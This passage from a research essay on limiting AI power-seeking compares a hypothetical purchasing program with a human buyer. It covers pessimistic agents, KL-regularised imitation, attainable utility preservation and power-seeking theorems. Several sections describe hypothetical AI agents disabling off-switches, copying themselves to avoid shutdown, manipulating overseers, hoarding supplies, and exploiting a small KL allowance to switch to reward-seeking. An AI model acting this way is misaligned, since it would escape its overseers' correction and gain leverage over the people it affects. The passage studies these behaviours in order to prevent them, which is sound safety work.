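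However, the remark is about other proposals, and the problem affects the pessimistic agent less. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor sets a minimum for the agent's performance, while safety comes from pessimism. The precedent theorem holds regardless of why an event is missing from the record. If the buyer never cornered a market only because she couldn't, cornering one is still unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic program probably won't be the first to do it. Her limited power matters more on the steps where the program defers to her, and most for an agent that learns to copy her.

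### A minimum without a maximum

Corollary 6 guarantees the pessimistic agent at least its mentor's reward in the long run, but it sets no upper limit, and Cohen and Hutter don't want one. They argue informally that an agent with no pessimism would be close to optimal, which people are not. They expect a more pessimistic agent still to do modestly better than a human, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism rises.

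Adding a maximum reward would do little to limit power. Suppose the program gets a reward of 1 on each day when no shelf is empty, and the buyer achieves this on 95 days out of 100. Her policy averages about 0.95 a day, so the program can improve on it by at most 0.05. But to cover the other five days, it might fill several warehouses or sign exclusive contracts with every supplier of wire. The reward depends only on whether a shelf is empty, so the program could acquire a great deal of leverage over other people while gaining a few hundredths of a point.

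### Copying someone at a thousand times her speed

The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove for their imitator starts from p, the probability that a bad event would happen if the mentor acted the whole time. It compares the imitator and the mentor over the same number of steps. At full speed, the purchasing program takes five million steps in a year of 250 days, which would take the buyer 1,000 years. So p is the probability that she would cause harm if she made five million choices in the program's position, not the probability that she causes harm in her present job. Most of those choices would come on days when the company had already placed thousands of orders, and her record contains no choices like these.

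The fairness condition, under which an action has the same effect whoever chose it, leads to the same conclusion. The buyer places 20 orders in an eight-hour day, so she takes 24 minutes over each one. The program runs around the clock and places 20,000, about one every four seconds. If the imagined buyer also took 24 minutes per order, suppliers would have time to restock between her orders but not between the program's, and the same order would get a different response depending on who placed it. The comparison is therefore fair only if the imagined buyer works as fast as the program. This is an inference from the definition of fairness, but it explains why the theorem doesn't capture the difference in speed, since it compares the program with a buyer who has her own habits and the program's speed.

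The imitator does handle her untested habits sensibly. Suppose its models include both the hypothesis that she would stop at some point and the hypothesis that she would keep buying, each with enough weight. At that point, the first hypothesis gives another order a probability of 0, and the second gives stopping a probability of 0. The lowest probabilities for the two actions add up to 0, so the program asks her. If she keeps saying yes, however, it will correctly imitate her by learning to corner the market on its own.

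### How people judge when they have more power

The buyer's answers could be worse in these situations than her record suggests. Machine-learning systems often fail when their inputs stop resembling their training data, a problem called distributional shift, and human judgement may have a similar weakness. Her sense of a normal order comes from days with 20 orders. But people can notice that a situation is strange and slow down, and careful reasoning has served them well in many environments unlike the ones in which their instincts developed. If a program sends her one familiar-looking order at a time, though, she may see nothing strange.

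Psychologists who study how power affects people's behaviour usually mean something narrower by "power" than attainable utility. In a paper on recalled experiences of power, Lammers and colleagues use a common definition, "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". The buyer gains this kind of power if other firms need the wire that she controls.

The largest body of evidence concerns a theory, proposed by Keltner and colleagues in 2003, that power makes people pursue rewards more actively, pay less attention to threats and show less restraint. Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, tested it on 432 manuscripts with 269,534 participants and found good support. Power was more strongly associated with pursuing rewards than with losing restraint, and it influenced behaviour mostly through emotion. According to a summary of the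 same research, the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), power also amplifies the traits that leaders already have. A buyer who was cautious before gaining power might therefore remain so.

Other reviews are less clear about restraint. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 154 papers and found that people with more actual power tended to feel more powerful, which reduced their restraint, but that actual power also increased restraint directly. Feeling powerful explained behaviour better than being powerful did. The buyer might feel no more powerful than before if she only answers occasional questions from the program, so it's hard to know which effect would be stronger. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found that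 temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how helpful people were to others.

Some individual experiments bear more directly on judgement, but they are small or disputed. In *Illusory control*, people who recalled having power, or who played a manager instead of a subordinate, believed they could influence outcomes they had no control over. A buyer with the same illusion might assume she could sell the wire again before anyone ran short. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated a different experiment on power with 295 participants, up from 113 in the original. They did not reproduce its effects on the pursuit of rewards, and reproduced only part of its effect on stereotyping, at a much smaller size. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the results largely supported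 them and that an unreliable measure could explain the weaker ones.

Playing a manager in a laboratory is also very different from placing 20,000 orders a day. This research gives a reason not to assume that the buyer's habits would stay the same if she had the program's reach, but it doesn't show that they would become dangerous.

### How a small divergence can permit near-optimal reward

Developers of language models commonly use another kind of comparison. They first train a model to predict text, then train it to earn reward while limiting how far it moves from the original model, called the base policy. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average amount of evidence that the agent's actions give an observer that they came from the agent and not from the base policy:

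$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\xi(\text{actions})}\right]$$

Here π is the agent's policy and ξ is the base policy. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is measured in bits, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. The divergence is infinite if the agent might take an action that is impossible under the base policy.

However, ξ is usually only a model of the people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives a simple example of how an agent can stay close to the model but not to the person. If the trusted person never takes some action but the model gives it a tiny probability, then the person and an agent that copies the model exactly both have a small divergence from the model, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

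The paper's main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of all computable models of the mentor. Each model starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before and now occurs, let U be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and let v be any value below the best achievable. Then there is a policy worth more than v with

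$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;<\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))$$

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a small constant. The last term, which is harder to estimate, is the length of a program that computes the product of the value v and the probability that the imitator gave to the history h so far.

For each model of the mentor, the proof adds a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then finds a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the variant needs Δ extra bits, its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two models make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from the mentor before then can change that ratio. Once E has happened, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on models in which the mentor pursues reward, and an agent that pursues reward in this way has a divergence of at most Δ bits.

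The proof of the precedent theorem also depends on the fact that evidence from before E can't refute a hypothesis about what happens after E. The agent in that theorem can't rule out a world that punishes it for causing E, so it avoids E because it plans for the worst. In the KL theorem, the imitator can't rule out a mentor who becomes ruthless after E, and the agent can exploit this hypothesis because the imitator averages over all its hypotheses.

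The theorem is relevant to power because, the paper argues, in many settings an agent could permanently secure near-maximal reward only by taking control of how people provide it and preventing them from interfering. The divergence needed for this doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. Suppose the four terms add up to 40 bits and the purchasing program places five million orders in a year. The divergence then averages 0.000008 bits per order, so an inspector comparing single orders with the buyer's habits would have almost nothing to detect.

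More training data barely helps. Simple events that haven't happened yet become rarer as the history grows, but the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting the agent by total variation, another common measure of distance, would work worse than using KL divergence, because the agent would raise the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the base policy copied the trusted person perfectly.

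In the paper's experiment, the agent played a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the base policy, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent learned that if the teacher said nothing, the student said nothing either, and that an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. With a limit of about 29 bits for the whole conversation, it used many of them early to switch to silence, then used few more to stay silent. GPT-3.5-turbo, as the judge, preferred the original model's conversations 88.7% of the time. With a limit of about 14 bits, it still preferred them 84.7% of the time.

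The silent teacher in the experiment is not powerful, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple. But the experiment does show an agent using a small allowance to make a lasting change in its behaviour.

The proposed remedy replaces the Bayesian imitator with Cohen and colleagues' cautious one. As long as the mentor's real policy is among the serious models, a policy within b bits of the cautious imitator is also within b bits of the real mentor. This restores the comparison with the buyer, but it still compares the program with what she would do in its position. If she would approve every order the program might place, a perfect copy of her has a divergence of 0 from her even when it places 20,000 orders a day.

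### Could enough pessimism limit power by itself?

The best argument against there being a gap is that the precedent theorem already covers power. "The company orders more than $1 million of goods in a day" is an event, and a program could easily check whether it happened. With a high enough β, the agent probably won't be the first to cause it, and nobody has to think of it in advance. The same applies to subtler events, such as "the program becomes able to corner the wire market", if a program can check for them within the agent's limits on computation.

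Cohen and Hutter also prove in Corollary 14 that, with the same probability as in the precedent theorem, an unprecedented event has no instrumental use to the agent. The agent's own worst-case estimate of any plan's value is 0 from the moment the plan causes such an event. If seizing the suppliers' warehouses would be unprecedented, the agent has no reason to seize them, even as a step towards something else.

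The price of this protection is the value of β that it requires. Cohen and Hutter don't calculate it for an example like this one, but it follows from their bound once one assumes how the agent assigns weights. Suppose it halves a world-model's weight for each extra bit of program, and that it takes 40 bits to add the $1 million event to the true model. Then c_E is 2^−40, or about 9 × 10^−13. Let the true model start with a weight of 0.1, and let the company accept a 1% chance of failure. Rearranging the theorem's bound gives

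$$1-\beta\;\le\;0.01\times c_E\times w(\mu)\;=\;0.01\times 2^{-40}\times 0.1\;\approx\;9\times10^{-16}$$

So the agent may ignore at most about one part in 10^15 of its total weight. Assuming 40 bits is generous, because that is only five characters of ordinary computer text, and the description would fit in 40 bits only if the language were well suited to adding up orders. If the description took 100 characters, or 800 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 10^−244.

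Learning from the buyer hardly changes this. Her orders can raise the true model's weight from 0.1 towards 1, which allows 1 − β to be up to ten times as large. They can't raise c_E, because the true model and its rival make the same predictions until the company spends more than $1 million in a day. The ratio would still be 2^−40 after another thousand years of buying at her usual pace.

Such a high β also protects against every other event that takes 40 bits or fewer to add. The proof shows that this protection can fail only if the true model's weight falls too far, and that condition is the same for all of these events. With probability at least 99%, the program would therefore never be the first to cause any of them. It would probably refuse to place a 21st order in a day, because that is also a simple event that the buyer never caused, and it might refuse to try a new brand of paper.

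Worse, some events are unavoidable. "The agent takes its 500,000th action" first happens on step 500,000, whatever the agent does on that step. If this event's rival is in the top set, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so the program must defer to the buyer. Suppose 20 of the 40 bits encode the figure of $1 million, and the other 20 encode the code that adds up the day's orders and compares the total with that figure. Any step number up to about a million also fits in 20 bits, and checking a step counter should take no more code than adding up orders. The program would then almost certainly have to ask the buyer on each of its first million or so steps, which would take her about 210 years at 20 orders a day.

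This derivation depends on the assumption about weights, which the theorem doesn't require. Designers could give more weight to models in which large orders lead to disaster and less to models in which the world ends on an arbitrary step. If the $1 million rival started with a tenth of the true model's weight, 1 − β could be as large as 0.0001, and the program would rarely have to ask about arbitrary steps. But the designers would then, in effect, have added a limit on power, because they would have decided in advance that large orders are dangerous and built that decision into the agent's beliefs.

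### What a separate limit on power would add

A term that measured power directly wouldn't depend on how many bits the agent needs to describe a large purchase. The designers could strengthen the limit without also making the program avoid new brands of paper or large step numbers. They could also set the limit relative to the buyer's capacity, which doesn't appear in β, c_E or w(μ).

Such a term could also penalize a large gain in power more than a small one, and it could apply each time, even when there is a precedent. The precedent theorem depends only on whether a precedent exists, so once the company has spent $20 million in one day, the theorem no longer protects against the first day above $1 million.

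A limit on power couldn't replace pessimism, because many disasters require little power. A program that orders one contaminated batch of baby food may kill someone without gaining any leverage over the market. The limit would also have to cover more than daily spending, since a program limited to $1 million in orders a day could still sign options on next year's wire or borrow against the stock it already holds.

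## How does attainable utility preservation measure a change in power?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in what an agent could achieve, so it can penalise the purchasing program for signing options on next year's wire without needing a list of every way to gain leverage. If the options would make it much easier for the program to hoard wire, the program loses reward for signing them, even though it hasn't bought any wire yet.

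### Calculating the penalty

Designers start with the reward for the task, R, and choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, each describing another goal. The agent estimates how well it could achieve these goals, but doesn't pursue them.

The estimate for goal i is a Q-value, written Q_i(s, a). This is the discounted reward that the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and pursued the goal as well as possible from then on. The agent makes the same estimate for doing nothing, written ∅. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues add up the differences over all the auxiliary goals:

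$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

They divide this by a scaling term, which is the total utility the agent could attain after doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the units of reward are arbitrary. If designers multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the agent's best plan for each goal would stay the same, but the unscaled penalty would be ten times as large. Designers can choose a different scaling term, and their choice matters when the agent is more powerful than its mentor. The weight λ loosely represents how wrong the designers think R might be.

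Suppose the purchasing program has two auxiliary goals, to hold as much wire as possible and to hold as much cash as possible. If it does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.2 for wire and 0.6 for cash, so the scaling term is 0.8. Ordering one unit of wire changes these values to 0.21 and 0.59. The penalty is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 0.025 after scaling. Signing exclusive contracts with every supplier changes the values to 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, or 0.5 after scaling.

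Suppose the order earns a task reward of 0.9 and the contracts earn 1, because they make an empty shelf even less likely. With λ = 1, the order nets 0.875 and the contracts net 0.5, so the program places the order. With λ = 0.1, the order nets 0.8975 and the contracts net 0.95, so the program signs the contracts.

Actions that the agent can quickly undo receive only a small penalty. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove a limit on how much attainable utility can differ between two states if the agent can reliably get from either one to the other within k steps. If values run from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 1 − γ^k for any goal, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, that is about 0.05. An order that the program could fully reverse within five steps would barely change how well it could achieve any goal, while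 the effect of a contract that binds the company for ten years has no such limit.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability, an earlier penalty by Krakovna and colleagues, counts only decreases in how easily the agent can reach various states. AUP penalises increases too, which may seem odd, since designers wouldn't mind if the agent became better at doing what they really want.

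AUP penalizes increases in attainable utility as well as decreases because the company also needs to be able to correct the program. Suppose the company plans to switch the program off at midnight. Once off, the program can't achieve anything, so its attainable utility is 0 for every goal. If it copies itself to another server before midnight, its attainable utility rises. AUP penalizes that increase, which a penalty only on decreases would miss. The same rule applies to the exclusive contracts, where most of the penalty came from the program's greater ability to hold wire.

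The simple formula can still miss most of the increase in power. At ten to midnight, the program could do nothing for one step and copy itself on the next. Each Q-value assumes that the program will pursue the goal as well as possible after the current step, so the value of doing nothing already includes the chance to escape later. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can disable its off-switch at either of two steps, and the auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Comparing one action with one step of inaction gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing survival with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor of 0.996 they use in their experiments.

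They address this by having the agent look further ahead. The agent uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing throughout. This detects the effect on shutdown, but it requires an accurate model.

AUP starts each comparison from the agent's present state. Comparing instead with a world in which the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its good work. For example, a robot might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks as it would have without the robot. Comparing from the present state avoids this, because once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe.

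However, this choice also discourages some repairs. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan described an agent that opens a door on its way out of a house. If it then does nothing, the wind will break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, which changes what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing. The agent is therefore penalized for preventing damage that its own action would have caused. Turner replied that he didn't yet know a clean way to keep the benefits of the comparison without this problem.

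### What unrelated goals can detect

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In their first experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, unrelated to vases or human safety. They found that as few as five such goals were still enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

This can work because achieving one goal often depends on the same things as achieving another. An agent that is switched off can't achieve either goal, and an agent that moves faster can achieve both sooner. If the purchasing program gained control of every warehouse in the region, its attainable utility would change for goals involving wire, paper or baby food, so almost any random selection of goals about goods would reveal the change. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation for this when he wrote the first paper, and that he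 began his work on power partly to find one.

The auxiliary goals do have to involve the right kind of variables. In Filan's example of a gas, people care about temperature and pressure but not the position of each molecule. Goals about individual molecules could make the agent sensitive to changes that nobody would notice. Turner suggested writing the auxiliary goals in the same terms as the task reward, which for the purchasing program would mean stock levels and orders.

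*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. AUP also measures the agent's abilities, not those of the people around it. Turner answered a similar point from Filan by saying that designers can specify a robot's possible actions much more easily than a person's. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, they haven't lost much. But people can lose abilities without the agent losing any. A workshop that can't afford wire at the new price may close, and AUP doesn't count the closure itself unless one of the program's goals depends on that workshop.

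### Why measure power?

Turner concentrates on power because of a claim he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. According to this conjecture, when an agent's goals differ from ours, the best plans for those goals tend to be catastrophic because they involve gaining power. If this is right, designers could prevent many catastrophes by removing the agent's incentive to gain power, without having to describe human values. Turner distinguishes the general idea of penalizing changes in power from any particular formula for it. The original AUP penalty only approximates a change in power, since it adds up changes in the agent's ability to achieve a few chosen goals.

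The conjecture has some support from theorems about which actions are optimal. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two positions and stay in either one. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to shutdown and the two positions. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent would enter the room in the other four. If the room had 99 positions, shutdown would be best in 1% of the assignments.

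In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, and no third action leads to either set. Then the action with more possible futures is optimal at least as often as the other, across the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. They also prove that states with more options tend to have more power.

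The best action doesn't always increase power, however. Turner describes someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. Spending a step to upgrade the teleporter would increase her power, but for almost every destination it would be better to leave at once. In a similar counterexample, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a power of 3/4 with one that leads to 2/3, and find that the one that leads to less power is more likely to be optimal.

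Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these results give little support to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. That fear is justified only if agents want power so much that they would accept terrible consequences to get it, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, for example, even though money would help him with many of his goals, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

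He also objects to counting reward functions. Someone who meets an old lady might help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these actions, most of the resulting rankings would put something other than helping first, but that is no reason to expect a decent person not to help. Designers don't choose rewards at random either. The company chose to reward full shelves, so a theorem about all the rewards it could have chosen doesn't establish what its program will do.

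Another of Thorstad's examples, called Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most assignments of reward. Either agents would tend to enter it, in which case designers have an easy way to contain them, or they would recognise that its states are much alike, in which case we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

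Turner's later work addresses part of this. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal policies to decision procedures that designers can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that when more power is at stake, a larger share of parameter settings leads to seeking it. But these results are still about the share of settings, so they don't show which settings designers would end up with. Thorstad replies that the extension's application to advanced AI is a conjecture that needs a separate argument.

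The case for AUP doesn't depend on settling this dispute. A company can limit a program's power without believing that most programs would misuse it, just as it can limit its employees' spending without believing that most of them are thieves.

Thorstad's point about the meaning of "power" is more of a problem. In the theorems, an agent gains power when it becomes better able to achieve goals, whether or not it gains any control over people. AUP defines power just as broadly. If the program learned to forecast demand more accurately, its attainable utility could rise for many goals, and AUP could penalize it even though it had gained no leverage over anyone.

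### Small gridworlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in 2019 in five gridworlds, which are small maps of squares where an agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. Each map offered a reward of 1 for a simple task and contained one possible side effect, with a penalty of 2 points that the agent never saw. The five side effects were pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a human, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet that was on its way to a human.

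The standard settings were 30 random auxiliary goals, a discount factor of 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agent learned its Q-values over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000. The main AUP agent then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the map. Turner and colleagues compared it with relative reachability, an agent with no penalty, and versions of AUP with one design choice changed.

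| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model, comparing one step | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
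| AUP penalising only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The reasoning behind the formula explains most of the failures. Agents that were penalized only for decreases disabled the off-switch, and agents that compared the world with one in which they had never acted put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted increases. The results are therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability. Turner and colleagues also note that Krakovna and colleagues' method passes the vase test when it doesn't discount the future.

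The agent never finished the task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent couldn't achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore equal to the scaling term, so the net reward was 1 − λ.

Only the off-switch test involved anything like power over people. On AXRP, Turner said AUP could help with narrow kinds of correction like being switched off, but he wouldn't call a capable AUP agent "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it. An agent that doesn't disable its off-switch can still manipulate the person who would press it.

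### The Game of Life

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved from the gridworlds, which had only dozens of states, to SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells in which the number of living neighbours determines whether each cell lives or dies at the next step. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds an agent, walls, crates and an exit. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side effects are the changes it causes to green cells, which don't affect the task reward.

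Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal and another 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For comparison, another agent learned from the task reward alone, using PPO, a standard algorithm.

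AUP did best on a task in which new yellow cells kept appearing at random. It earned 11% more reward than the PPO agent and caused 39% as many side effects. On an easier building task without the new cells, it caused about 28% as many side effects as PPO and earned more reward. The other results were weaker. With more green cells to avoid, AUP caused 63% as many side effects as PPO and earned less reward. On a task that rewarded removing red cells, it matched PPO's reward but prevented only a quarter of the side effects.

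A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on two of the four tasks. However, agents with this penalty usually earned less reward, and often earned none when new cells kept appearing. This supports the idea that AUP lets an agent make changes it can reverse.

The single goal reflected regularities that the network had learned in the grid, so it was not entirely arbitrary. When Turner and colleagues replaced the network with a random formula applied to a blurred view, AUP still prevented 48% of the side effects on the task with new cells, but it did little on the other tasks. To their surprise, four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. The results were again sensitive to the weight. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving. They tested the agents on the levels they had trained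 on, and no test measured whether an agent gained power over anyone.

### A related penalty for language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests the same structure on much larger systems, replacing the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The method raises λ after a violation and lowers it after a safe action, so that the average rate of violations approaches a target.

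In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with moral choices, while five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Without a penalty, the player committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5. In a second game with a target of 10%, the violation rate fell from 30% to 8.2% and the player kept 76% of the reward. Overman and Bayati report that results for a coding agent were similarly close to the targets.

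They also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in a gridworld where the number of animals changed with the seasons. In the summer example, the AUP agent caused more harm than the other agent (88 against 61) and spent longer waiting. In winter, it caused less harm (19 against 55) but visited fewer squares (19 against 36). These are single runs of 70 steps, so they illustrate how a fixed weight can suit one season better than another but don't show how large the difference usually is.

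The language-model experiments don't test a limit on power, because the overseers scored qualities such as honesty and fairness instead of what the agent could achieve. The guarantee covers an average over many steps, and it assumes that the baseline action is always safe and that the system can observe each violation. Overman and Bayati say the guarantee is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. If the purchasing program placed 20,000 orders a day, a 5% target would allow an average of 1,000 violations a day.

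### No mentor and no probability of harm

The original AUP formula doesn't include the buyer. Two companies with the same program and market would calculate the same penalty for an order, even if one company's buyer could place 20 orders a day and the other's could place 20,000. Because the formula compares the program's power after an order only with its power after doing nothing, it may penalize a purchase that the buyer makes every week but not one that she would never approve.

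The formula also doesn't limit the probability of harm. *Conservative Agency* proves that, with enough exploration and suitable learning rates, the agent's estimates of the penalised reward converge with probability 1. The agent can therefore learn the reward its designers specified, but this doesn't guarantee that it will behave safely. It will still take a penalised action if the task reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty, as the program did when λ was 0.1. Turner says in his dissertation that he doesn't present a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

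Raising λ increases the penalty for changing attainable utility, but λ has no proven connection to probability, unlike β in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. Overman and Bayati note that the original method has no formal guarantee on the rate of violations and no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

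## Should a power penalty be scaled by the agent's power or the mentor's?

The simplest way to include the buyer in the AUP formula is through the scaling term, which determines whether a change in power counts as large or small. A change that is small compared with what the agent can already do can be large compared with what its mentor can do. Researchers don't appear to have published a comparison of scaling by the agent's power and scaling by the mentor's, so the effects have to be worked out from the formula.

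### One gain, two scaling terms

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for each unit of goods that the company obtains in a day. The buyer's attainable utility is then 20, and the program's is 20,000. The program opens accounts with more suppliers, which would let it place 22,000 orders a day. Its gain of 2,000 is 0.1 times its own power and 100 times the buyer's. The penalty is therefore 0.1λ if designers divide by the program's power and 100λ if they divide by the buyer's.

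If λ is 0.5, these penalties are 0.05 and 50. Suppose the new accounts raise the program's average reward from 0.95 to 1 a day. Without discounting, the extra reward would offset a penalty of 0.05 in one day and a penalty of 50 in 1,000 days.

At any single moment, though, changing the scaling term is the same as changing λ. Dividing by the buyer's power with λ = 0.0005 gives the same penalty as dividing by the program's power with λ = 0.5. The choice of scaling term matters once the program's power changes or designers use the same λ for several programs of different sizes.

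| Growth in daily orders | Divided by the program's power | Divided by the buyer's power |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 22,000 | 0.1λ | 100λ |
| 200,000 to 202,000 | 0.01λ | 100λ |
| 200,000 to 220,000 | 0.1λ | 1,000λ |

When designers divide by the program's own power, the penalty for the same 2,000 orders falls to a tenth once the program is ten times as powerful. If they instead set a strict limit, letting the program gain at most 10% of its own power per step, it could grow from 20,000 orders a day to about 197,000 after 24 steps (1.1^24 is about 9.8). If the limit were 10% of the buyer's power, the program could add two orders a day at each step and would reach 20,048 after 24 steps.

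Dividing by the agent's own power also penalizes gradual growth less than sudden growth. A single jump from 20,000 to 197,000 orders incurs a penalty of about 8.85λ, while reaching the same level in 24 steps of 10% incurs 2.4λ in total. Dividing by the buyer's power removes this difference, because the total penalty is about 8,850λ either way.

The discount affects how designers can choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Turner later argued that this works if the penalty for any catastrophic plan is, for example, at least ten times the penalty for the most drastic acceptable plan. The agent would then do something useful well before λ was low enough to make a catastrophic plan worthwhile. But if designers divide the penalty by the agent's own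 power, 24 steps of 10% growth in that power use up almost the whole margin. The penalty for a purchase large enough to corner the market would then be about the same as the penalty for an acceptable purchase when they set λ.

*Conservative Agency* also offers another scaling term, the penalty for some mild action. In the earlier example with wire and cash as auxiliary goals, ordering one unit of wire had an unscaled penalty of 0.02, and signing exclusive contracts had one of 0.4. If the mild action is a one-unit order, signing the contracts counts as 20 one-unit orders. The buyer could then understand the penalty weight as the reward the program gives up per one-unit order's worth of impact.

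This option also keeps the penalty from changing when designers add a constant to an auxiliary reward. The constant doesn't change the best plan for that reward, but it increases the total attainable utility. With a discount factor of 0.996, an extra reward of 1 on every step adds 250 to each Q-value. The differences between actions stay the same, so dividing by the total shrinks the penalty even though the agent's power hasn't changed. If designers divide by the penalty for a mild action instead, the extra 250 cancels out.

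Dividing the penalty by the effect of a mild action, such as placing one more order, can also put it on the buyer's scale. One more order adds one unit to the day's total whether the program can place 20,000 orders or 200,000, so for this goal, 20 ordinary orders always amount to one day of the buyer's work. For other goals, the effect of the mild action may depend on the program's power. If a goal is worth 1 once the company holds 1,000 units, an extra order makes almost no difference to a program that can easily reach the target. The scaling term is then close to zero, and the penalty for anything that does affect the goal becomes huge.

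### Turner's revisions for very capable agents

Turner recognised that a penalty divided by the agent's own power shrinks as the agent gains power. In 2020, he revised the formula in several steps for an agent so capable that it can instantly work out the best plan for any goal. He first made staying switched on the only auxiliary goal. Most ways of gaining power also help an agent stay on, so this goal detects resource hoarding as well as shutdown avoidance. But a clever agent might become far better at its own task without becoming measurably better at staying on.

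Turner therefore made the agent's own task the auxiliary goal. An agent would seek power to do better at its task, so he reasoned that penalising any increase in its ability to do the task would remove the incentive to seek power. The agent maximises task reward minus a penalty. This can never exceed the most task reward it could earn, so limiting that maximum also limits how well the agent can do after the penalty.

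This change penalized the agent just for doing its job, because a Q-value includes the reward for the current step. Turner removed that reward and compared only the agent's positions afterwards. An agent that fills a shelf today is no longer penalized if its prospects tomorrow are the same as if it had waited. But the penalty also no longer discourages a harmful action whose whole benefit comes immediately.

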